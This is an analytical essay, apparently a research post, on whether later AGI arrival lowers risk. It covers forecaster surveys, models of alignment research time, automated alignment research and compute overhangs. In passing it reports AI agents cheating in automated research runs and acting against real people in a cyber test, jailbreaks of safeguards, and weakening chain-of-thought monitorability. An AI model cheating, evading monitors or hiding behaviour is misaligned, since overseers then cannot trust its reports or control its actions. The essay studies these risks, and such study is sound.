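Both people believe that a fifteen-year wait would add ten points to the risk, but a survey that collected only their average dates and overall risks would show that the person with the later date is far less worried. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

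The arithmetic is simple if everyone thinks that each year of delay changes the risk by the same amount, *b*. Let *a* be the risk a person assigns to arrival in 2030 and *m* their average arrival date. Their overall risk is *a* + *b*(*m* − 2030), and the slope of risk against date across people is

slope across people = *b* + Cov(*a*, *m*) / Var(*m*)

Here Var(*m*) is the variance of the dates, and Cov(*a*, *m*) is the covariance of the dates with *a*. The covariance is negative if people who expect AGI early are also more pessimistic about any given date. In the example, *b* is +0.67 points per year and the second term is −3.9, so the slope across people is −3.2. If each person gives only one date and one risk, we can estimate only the sum of the two terms, but someone deciding whether to delay AGI needs to know *b*.

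The second term could plausibly be negative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who pictures AI as an agent that quickly learns to act on its own might well expect AGI sooner and also expect it to be harder to control whatever year it arrives, in which case the early date would not be the cause of their pessimism.

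One reader who replied to Lifland's 2022 thread noticed something similar in their own forecasts. The reader had often said that humanity would probably be all right if two well-known forecasters with later dates were correct, and would have put the overall risk below 50% using one of those forecasters' dates. But the reader's estimate of the risk if AGI arrived about twenty years later was higher than expected. The reader explained that assuming AGI arrives late is different from assuming those forecasters are right about timing, because it could arrive late for other reasons.

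### What a deadline does to the numbers

The summit question has the same problem as the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios. It counted only catastrophes before 2100, so even someone who thinks the arrival date doesn't affect the overall risk would give a higher probability of catastrophe if AI arrives early.

In a hypothetical case, the risk of catastrophe is 30% whenever AGI arrives, and any catastrophe comes an average of twenty years later, at a constant yearly rate. The share of catastrophes that happen within *y* years of arrival is then 1 − e^(−*y*/20). The risk measured by a question with a 2100 deadline would be 29% if AGI arrives in 2030, 26% if it arrives in 2060, 19% in 2080, 7% in 2095, and zero after 2100.

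This lag has little effect on the summit results if AGI arrives near attendees' median dates. Moving arrival from 2030 to 2045 lowers the counted risk by only one point. But a forecast with an early median can still have a long tail. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives very soon, published forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. So even people who take very early arrival seriously may see more than a 10% chance that superintelligence won't arrive by 2100.

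Suppose one attendee gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and another gives it 80%, and both put the risk at 30% whenever it arrives. Ignoring the lag, they would report risks of 28.5% and 24%. The 4.5-point difference is most of the six-point drop that the correlation implies for one standard deviation in the date. The organisers didn't publish each attendee's probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, so we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from differences in that probability.

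In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median expert gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. In both groups, more than half of the risk before 2100 falls after 2050, and there is no reason to think it stops at the end of the century. The tournament had a separate question on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists.

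A large disagreement about AI risk can look much smaller over a longer horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader class of very bad outcomes from AI, the two groups gave about 40% and 30%. Some of that convergence must come from the broader definition, but many of the sceptics also seem to have expected trouble after 2100.

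A question can avoid the problem by asking about the long run, or about a fixed number of years after AGI arrives.

### What the larger surveys can and cannot show

In their 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be "in the long run", with no deadline. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. On a separate question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2% without a deadline and 14.4% with a hundred-year deadline. Different people answered the two versions, and a gap that small could be chance.

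The survey is also large enough to measure the link between date and outcome much more precisely than the summit could. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence and 2,704 answered the long-run question. At least 1,714 + 2,704 − 2,778 = 1,640 people must have answered both, by the same reasoning as the Fréchet bounds. With 1,640 people, the 95% interval around a correlation near zero would extend about 0.05 on either side, compared with about 0.25 for 59 people.

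Grace and colleagues compared opinions by region, type of employer and how much people had thought about the subject, but did not compare the outcomes that early and late forecasters expected. Anyone can now make that comparison, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised responses. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for working with them. The code comes from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the answers about dates, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). An analyst would have to treat the two forms of the timing question separately, because the form strongly affected the dates people gave. The result would still be a correlation across people, with the usual limitations of such correlations.

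The published results contain two hints, which support different answers. Respondents who studied for their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. That fits the summit pattern, but on the long-run question the same group gave extremely bad outcomes the usual 5% and was more hopeful about extremely good ones.

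The other hint is how answers changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% and answers to the extinction questions hardly changed. If researchers thought early arrival was much more dangerous, their risk estimates should have risen, other things being equal. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and seeing such systems may have reassured some people about the danger while also leading them to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner.

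Newer data may come soon. Grace wrote in *FAQ*, an October 2025 post, that AI Impacts had run a 2024 round and that the results would follow.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel comes closer to measuring what each person believes about speed and risk. In its spring 2026 wave on timing, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. In the next wave, panellists estimated the risk under both rapid and slow progress, so the gap between the medians of 10% and 2% by 2100 doesn't come from comparing people who expect fast progress with people who expect slow progress. These answers avoid the reversal in the two-forecaster example, but they still count only the risk up to a fixed deadline.

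In the same wave, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the median expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Subtracting AI's share leaves about five percentage points for all other causes in both cases, though subtracting medians is crude. If that estimate is right, the panel doesn't expect fast AI to do much to protect people from pandemics and wars this century.

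The institute reported AGI dates and catastrophe risks in separate waves. It tracks individual panellists and has already matched 264 people's answers from the first wave to the eighth, so it could presumably check whether those who predicted early AGI dates also gave higher risks of catastrophe.

### Which pace would researchers prefer?

Grace and colleagues also asked 675 of their respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future".

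| Preferred pace | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster than now | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster than now | 22.8% |
| Same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower than now | 29.9% |
| Much slower than now | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. With 675 people, that gap is too small to show which side is larger among AI researchers generally. But three times as many people wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

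For anyone considering a delay, this question has an advantage over a correlation, because each respondent compares several speeds instead of reporting one date and one risk. Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", which rules out the worry that a careful company might slow down while its rivals don't. But optimism about humanity's future includes cures and prosperity as well as survival, so a respondent who thinks faster progress is more dangerous could still choose it for its benefits. Of those who answered another question in the survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, so a wish for speed doesn't imply indifference to safety.

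The released data could show whether the researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence soonest are the ones who want AI progress to slow down. The survey software assigned the two questions independently, so about 400 people should have answered both.

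## Does later arrival give alignment research time that counts?

The argument that later AI will be safer because researchers will have more time assumes that alignment research mainly needs calendar years. If researchers can do useful work only with AI close to the dangerous kind, a world that gets AGI in fifteen years may be no better prepared than one that gets it in three.

### What more years could bring

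A longer wait gives the field time to grow. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. This growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

Some research takes years however many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of them in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. Hiring more people therefore can't produce a solution in under 25 years. If AGI were 26 years away, bringing it two years closer would be fatal, even if doing so let researchers finish all 900 person-years of the divisible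 work. Soares thinks real research resembles this because technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation finds better ones. Five years won't be enough if alignment needs three such rounds.

One commenter objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as fast wartime progress shows. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, so large teams wouldn't know what to build. Ord also thought that long sequences of research were a reason to start early, but he was less sure of this reason than of his others. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

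Extra years also leave room for warning incidents, but they do more to help institutions respond to these incidents than to bring them about. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing within two months of the report. A legislature or a whole industry would presumably need longer. The incident happened because the agents were capable enough to cause it, so ten more years with weak AI wouldn't have produced the same warning.

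### Two models of research time

In a calendar-time model, researchers find a solution at a constant rate *r*, whatever AI they have to work with. The chance that they have one after *T* years is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

At a rate of 5% a year, the chance is about 14% if AGI comes in three years and 53% if it comes in fifteen.

In a final-window model, researchers can make progress on alignment only during the final *w* years, when they have systems close to the dangerous ones, but they then progress much faster. At a rate of 50% a year, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.5*w*), or about 39% for a one-year window and 78% for a three-year window. The arrival date doesn't appear in this formula, so delay helps only if it lengthens the window, and it does harm if it shortens it.

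These rates are only illustrations, but the risk schedules from Lifland and the Metaculus page give some idea of which rates are plausible for the calendar-time model. Suppose risk is proportional to the chance that nobody has found a solution. The midpoints of the periods 2025–2030 and 2030–2040 are seven and a half years apart. Between them, Lifland's risk falls from 60% to 55%, which implies a rate of about 1% a year, and the Metaculus risk falls from 50% to 28%, which implies about 8%. Both schedules reflect other factors besides research time, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

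There is even less evidence about the final window. A commenter on Soares's post valued each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence at 0.5–1% of the value of the future. In the final-window model, lengthening the window from one year to two raises the chance of a solution by 24 percentage points, from 39% to 63%. For that doubling to add only one point, the rate of finding a solution would have to be either about 1% a year, in which case the window hardly helps, or so high that a single year is almost always enough.

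A constant rate also leaves out growth in the field and steps that must happen in sequence. If the field grew by 10% a year and the rate grew in proportion, the calendar-time chance would be 16% after three years and 81% after fifteen. If a solution took three sequential steps, each at a rate of 15% a year, the average wait would still be twenty years, but the chance would be 1% after three years and 39% after fifteen. In Soares's example, both chances would be zero because neither date allows 25 years.

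### Mixing the two

Research probably benefits both from years and from access to advanced systems, but a forecaster could combine them in more than one way. Either kind of work may be able to succeed alone, in which case ordinary research continues at 5% a year and the window adds 50% a year while it lasts. Or both may be necessary, because researchers need theory to know what to look for and can check whether they have found it only with advanced systems. A forecaster could also give even odds to each of the original models.

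| Assumption | AGI in 3 years, 1-year window | AGI in 15 years, 1-year window | AGI in 3 years, 3-year window | AGI in 15 years, 3-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only calendar time counts | 14% | 53% | 14% | 53% |
| Only the final window counts | 39% | 39% | 78% | 78% |
| Either kind of work can succeed | 48% | 71% | 81% | 89% |
| Both kinds are necessary | 5% | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| Even odds on the top two rows | 27% | 46% | 46% | 65% |

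If either kind of work can succeed alone, twelve more years before AGI raise the chance of a solution by over twenty percentage points with a one-year window, but by fewer than ten with a three-year window, because three years is usually long enough to find a solution anyway. If both kinds are necessary, the same delay almost quadruples the chance however long the window is, though the chance stays below one half. A forecaster who gives the two cases even odds should value twelve more years before AGI about as much as two more years in the window.

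A solution also has to reach the people building AGI, and they have to be willing to make the sacrifices it requires, but the table includes neither condition.

### Can the work wait for the final years?

Many people in the field expect most of the important alignment work to happen shortly before dangerous AI arrives. In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman lists reasons why a year would be worth more then. Researchers would have more powerful AI to help them and a clearer idea of which systems they need to align. The field would be larger, governments would be paying attention, and AI companies could apply safety measures to the actual system. Stein-Perlman thinks this later time is, roughly speaking, more valuable, but that it is unclear how much more, even for particular goals.

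Ord attributes part of the difference to nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem, or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth, skills and choosing a direction. That decade is over, but by Ord's reasoning the right time for specific research depends on how far away AGI is, which is still uncertain.

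None of this is a reason to want AGI sooner. Steven Byrnes, in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, compares rushing to the final stage with having every alignment researcher hibernate for the years skipped. The final stage will come anyway, and the work done in the meantime is a bonus. Someone who thinks early research achieves almost nothing should therefore expect delay to bring little benefit but no harm, unless it makes the final stage shorter or more crowded.

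Alignment research probably gains less from each additional year if AI stays weak. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would eventually have stalled for lack of anything informative to study, but thought the field was still very far from that point. In a model, the rate of alignment progress would therefore fall during a long pause in AI capabilities and recover when they advance again.

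Byrnes also argues that a final window is of little use to people who haven't prepared for it. New concepts can take years to develop and years more to win acceptance. Software tools need building, testing and rebuilding. A company that wants ten times as many alignment researchers in a hurry will have to hire people who know less or need long training. Even a researcher who can reliably reproduce a dangerous behaviour may not know how to fix it, or may apply a patch that only teaches the AI to hide it. The solution might be to start again with a different design, which nobody will have time to do in the last months.

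*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, describes the disagreement in terms of how human and AI research combine. In an additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or machines do it. AI will eventually do far more than people, so human work today adds little. In a multiplicative model, people direct and judge what the AI produces, so their understanding limits how much of its output they can use. Early human research makes all the later AI research more productive.

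The arrival date can matter even if all the decisive work happens in the final window, because earlier preparation can speed up that work. If twelve more years of preparation doubled the rate of progress during a one-year window, the chance of a solution would rise from 39% to 63%, the same as if the window had lasted two years. The effect of preparation on the rate is therefore as important as the length of the window.

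A commenter on the post doubted that expertise in a particular problem would be the limiting factor for long. They thought developing ways to oversee AI was more useful, because better oversight would let researchers in every specialty use more powerful systems safely. This work is also preparation that has to happen before the window opens.

### Which research needs which kind of time

Theoretical work on what goals and minds are fits the calendar-time model best, especially the version with several steps in sequence. Researchers can do it without advanced AI, and Soares thinks the field needs a lot of it. Studying how a nearly dangerous system behaves fits the final-window model, since the system doesn't exist until then. This study is also easy to divide among many people. Soares's clearest example of divisible work is many researchers studying an artificial mind, provided their tools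 let them see inside it.

Much current research falls between these. Researchers can develop interpretability tools, tests for deception and ways of supervising AI on today's models, but the value of these methods depends on whether they will work on later ones. A commenter on the additive-versus-multiplicative post suggested that, before the final stage, people should concentrate on oversight, on work that will be hard to speed up with AI (such as concepts and policy), and on problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can speed up. Extra years would help with this last group even if they only made the problems precise enough to give to an AI, without solving them.

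In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans for an uncertain arrival date. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They assume that capability will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort increase gradually, which would let them test each measure on one generation of AI before they need it on the next. They make no assumption about how many years each increase in capability takes. If they are right that gradual progress matters more than the arrival date, AI that arrives late in one large jump could be more dangerous than AI that arrives early through many small steps.

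### Does alignment work carry over to newer models?

Newer models are often better protected. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared thirteen families of models and found that Alibaba's newer Qwen models resisted harmful requests significantly better than their predecessors, with a similar trend for Mistral and GLM.

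Other results are less encouraging. The same comparison found that smaller models DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model were consistently less safe than the models they were built from. Training for a new ability apparently undid some of the earlier safety work. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that safety did not rise steadily over four generations of Google's Gemma models. With only three runs per model, however, comparisons between two models could not reach conventional statistical significance.

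Developers seem to learn from one generation of models to the next, but they have to apply the lessons again each time. These studies also mostly measure whether a model refuses to help someone do harm. A developer can improve refusals without knowing how to give a far more capable system the right aims.

Tests of individual methods give more direct evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. Some of the larger models came from different developers, which strengthens the result. But the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the larger models were about the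 same age as the smaller ones, so the tests don't show whether the methods work on a new generation. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The DeepSeek result suggests that they might not.

A method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) carried over less well. Agents developed it on chat tasks, and it then closed 94% of a performance gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full production system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about automated research in general, but it does show that success on small models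 doesn't guarantee success on large ones.

### How much alignment research can AI do?

AI already does some kinds of alignment research better than people. The April 2026 Anthropic study looked at weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the stronger model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and closed 97% of the same gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

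Chen and colleagues' agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. They also outperformed 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours, and starting from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test an idea and try again while the humans couldn't. But the ability to make more than 150 attempts at one problem is a large part of what makes automated research useful.

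Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the experiment closest to what a final window might require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The scores cover only the ten problems in the study, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally aligned overall.

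All these tasks had automatic scores. Anthropic concluded from the April study that automated research is already practical for problems of this kind, and that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Waiting for humans to find better training methods is therefore less valuable than it was when Soares and Ord wrote, but time spent working out what to measure may be more valuable, because each good measure now gives automated researchers something to work on.

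Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the hardest part of alignment can't be scored in this way. Researchers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they must study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. People are unreliable at such judgements. An AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the errors they are least likely to notice, and copies of the same model may all make the same error.

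The result could be a convincing safety report that is badly wrong, even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging the research. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here that experiment could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* also starts with the difficulty of evaluating work by AI that isn't working against people. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward, both of which they consider unsolved. Developers could train AI on tasks people can check and hope that its good judgement extends to other tasks, or they could break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

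Even a small share of work that only people can do would limit how much automation speeds up the whole. If AI did 80% of the work a hundred times faster and people did the other 20% at their usual pace, the whole would go about five times faster. The final-window model assumes ten times as much progress per year as the calendar-time model does. With AI still working a hundred times faster, automation alone could produce that speedup only if people did no more than about 9% of the work.

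### Are newer systems easier or harder to check?

The work left to people gets harder if they can't see what an AI is doing. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new opportunity to catch bad intentions that might not last. In December 2026, a UK AI Security Institute study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor frontier AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Stronger safeguards against misuse therefore don't mean that newer systems are easier to check.

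The loss matters for automated alignment research too. In the August experiments, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal them in its reasoning. It warned that future models might not.

Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as AI grows more capable. That would make the final window less productive than a simple comparison with today's research suggests. If the difficulty of supervision cut the rate from 50% to 25% a year, the chance of a solution in a three-year window would fall from 78% to 53%, no better than fifteen years of ordinary research in the calendar-time model. Developing better ways of checking AI before the window opens could prevent some of that loss.

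## Does later arrival make the final rise in capability faster or slower?

How long the final window lasts depends largely on takeoff speed, and people disagree about how that speed relates to the arrival date. Some expect AGI to improve quickly if it arrives early, because an early date would be evidence that capability is easy to get. Others expect it to improve quickly if it arrives late, because more chips and better algorithms will be available by then.

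### Early arrival as a sign of easy progress

In a comment on a draft of Joe Carlsmith's report, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that short timelines imply a fast takeoff. The draft gave a risk of about 10% if dangerous AI became feasible by 2070 and companies had strong incentives to build it. Kokotajlo thought the risk should be at least 50% if it became feasible by 2035. He conceded that the date has little bearing on whether AI will try to deceive people or want to disempower them, but argued that it does affect whether AI will be able to disempower them. If timelines are short, developers who have just built alarming AI can get much more alarming AI by scaling up slightly. AI would probably also spend less time in the range between ordinary and outstanding human ability.

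The argument is easier to examine in terms of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs a tenth as much computing power counts the same as ten times as many chips. The time it takes to cross a gap in capability is then

years = log(increase in effective compute needed) / log(growth per year)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap takes two years to close and a ten-thousandfold gap takes four. If AGI arrives early, the gap between today's AI and AGI must have been small. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence is correspondingly small, takeoff will be short.

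Carlsmith doubted that last step. He replied that scaling might be enough to make some dangerous systems feasible by 2035, but not to make AI strongly superhuman soon afterwards at nearly every task, including tasks that take a long time or offer little data to learn from. He also expected warning incidents even on that schedule.

Growth may also be faster in the near future than later, which would favour Kokotajlo's conclusion even if Carlsmith is right about distances. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power as quickly as they have been. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow AI progress unless automated research made up the difference.

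### How an overhang builds up

The opposing argument starts from a compute overhang. Suppose governments cap frontier training for three years. Chip factories keep working, and companies use the new chips to serve customers with existing models. Researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the cap ends, a company can move chips from serving customers to training and start a far larger run than any before the cap. It can then use the same chips to run many copies of the new model, which can help with research.

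Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. In a 2024 study of language models, it found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of nearly three a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the total stock, four- to fivefold a year, but the example below assumes that these runs use a constant share of the stock.

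Over three years, the stock grows by a factor of 3.3³, or about 36, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3³, or 27. Together, these increase effective compute about 970-fold.

The size of the jump depends on what the cap limits. If it limits the computing power in each training run, companies can still use better algorithms, so effective compute rises 27-fold during the cap and jumps another 36-fold when it ends. If the cap limits capability, companies can't use the better algorithms either, and the whole 970-fold increase comes when the cap ends.

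Without a cap, effective compute would grow by 3.3 × 3, or 9.9 times, a year, so a 970-fold jump equals three years of ordinary progress. The overhang compresses those three years into the time the next training run takes, without taking AI further than it would have gone anyway. If AGI needs ten times today's effective compute and superintelligence needs 300 times, then without a cap AGI arrives in about a year and superintelligence a year and a half after that. After a three-year cap on capability, the jump covers both levels, so a single training run could pass them.

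Capping chip production as well makes the jump smaller, but by less than one might expect. Because the stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold in the past year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. If factories kept repeating last year's output, they would add another 70% of today's stock each year, so the stock would still triple in three years.

Investment might also fall even without a limit on factories, because a cap on training makes new chips less valuable. Suppose buyers halve their purchases of computing power each year, and algorithms improve only twofold a year because there are fewer experiments.

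| During a three-year cap on capability | Growth in chip stock | Gain in algorithms | Jump when the cap ends | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms grow as now | 36× | 27× | 970× | 3.0 years |
| Chip production stays at last year's level | 3.1× | 27× | 83× | 1.9 years |
| Factories make no new AI chips | 1× | 27× | 27× | 1.4 years |
| Investment falls and research slows | 1.6× | 8× | 13× | 1.1 years |

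If the cap limits only computing power per run, the jump comes only from growth in the chip stock, so stopping chip production would eliminate it. If investment falls, the 13-fold jump would still be enough to reach AGI in the example, but superintelligence would be well over a year away at the old rate of growth.

It is hard to say whether investment would fall. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. More revenue means more money for chips, and revenue might keep growing for a while under a cap because customers are still finding uses for existing models. But Todd also notes that competition from open-source models holds prices down. If the best models stopped improving, open-source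 ones would catch up and prices would presumably fall further.

### Past overhangs and the pause debate of 2023

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies in 2023 and found no clear examples. This is some evidence that progress seldom jumps back to its old trend after an interruption. But an AI company can move chips from serving customers to training a new model by changing the software, and most technologies have no equivalent.

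AI's history contains a partial example. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the computing power used in notable training runs doubled about every twenty months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. This was partly because researchers discovered how well neural networks run on graphics chips, which the video game industry had already paid to develop. Computing power built for another purpose let AI training runs grow faster than chips were improving. The example is only partial because nobody had capped training runs beforehand, and the catching up took years.

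In February 2023 OpenAI used the overhang argument to support building AGI early, writing that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because less unused computing power would have accumulated. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, partly because hardware and algorithms would keep improving during it, so capability would jump when it ended.

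At the rates used above, a six-month pause would have released at most about a threefold jump (the square root of 9.9), so the objection is stronger against long pauses than against the one in the letter. OpenAI's argument also assumed that chips would pile up whatever AI companies did. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production. No pause took place, so neither side's prediction was tested. But the chip industry has changed since graphics cards were first used for AI. It now sells its most advanced products mainly to AI companies, so a fall in investment under a cap is more plausible than it would have been in 2010.

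### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson built a "compute-centric" model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in 2023. He measured takeoff from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, to AI that can do all of it. His central guess was that training the more capable AI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected the transition to take about three years and significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year.

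At 9.9-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to close. Davidson's estimate was shorter partly because AI that can already do a fifth of the work will speed up the research needed for the rest.

If nobody imposed a cap and advanced AI arrived late, companies might have stopped raising their spending on chips by then. If the computing power in training runs grew 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improved twofold a year, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year. By the same calculation as before, crossing the gap would take nine years, not counting help from AI. Later arrival would therefore mean a slower takeoff, as Kokotajlo's argument suggests.

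A cap could reverse this. Suppose governments capped capability for three years just as AI reached the 20% level, while chips and algorithms kept growing at current rates. When the cap ended, the resulting 970-fold jump could take AI across about three of the four factors of ten in Davidson's gap in one training run. If investment had fallen instead, the jump would be 13-fold and would cover a little over a quarter of the gap.

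### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* measured the gaps between levels of AI capability in years of research by humans without AI tools, then estimated how much AI would speed that research up. It estimated that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years of human research, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380. AI would multiply the pace of research by 25 at the start of that period and by 250 at the end. The research would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25, but about four months if the multiplier rose steadily, which matches the forecast's median dates of July 2027 for the superhuman researcher and November 2027 for the superintelligent one. Reaching superintelligence would then take another 95 years of human research, with a median date of April 2028.

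These multipliers depend on ability, not the date, so the calculation would give much the same takeoff if the superhuman researcher arrived in 2040. The interval on the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so knowing when one milestone arrives does little to predict when the next will.

Work that nobody can speed up limits AI research, just as it limits alignment research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this limit on AI research as an objection to AI 2027. For research to go 250 times faster, no more than 0.4% of the original work could stay at its old pace, even if everything else became instantaneous. Waiting for a large experiment to finish could easily take up that 0.4%. More chips would shorten some of this waiting, so here too an overhang could make takeoff faster.

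In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures Model. It tracks effective compute, the automation of coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to investigate. The model forecasts both the dates of milestones and the speed of progress between them. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

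Early evidence in 2026 suggested a later and slower takeoff than *AI 2027* had predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027.

Their forecasts nevertheless moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The team extrapolated by assuming that the part of the speed-up above one keeps doubling at a regular interval. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as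 fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two and five times as fast after three. The team's dates became only slightly earlier, but it was more confident in them.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

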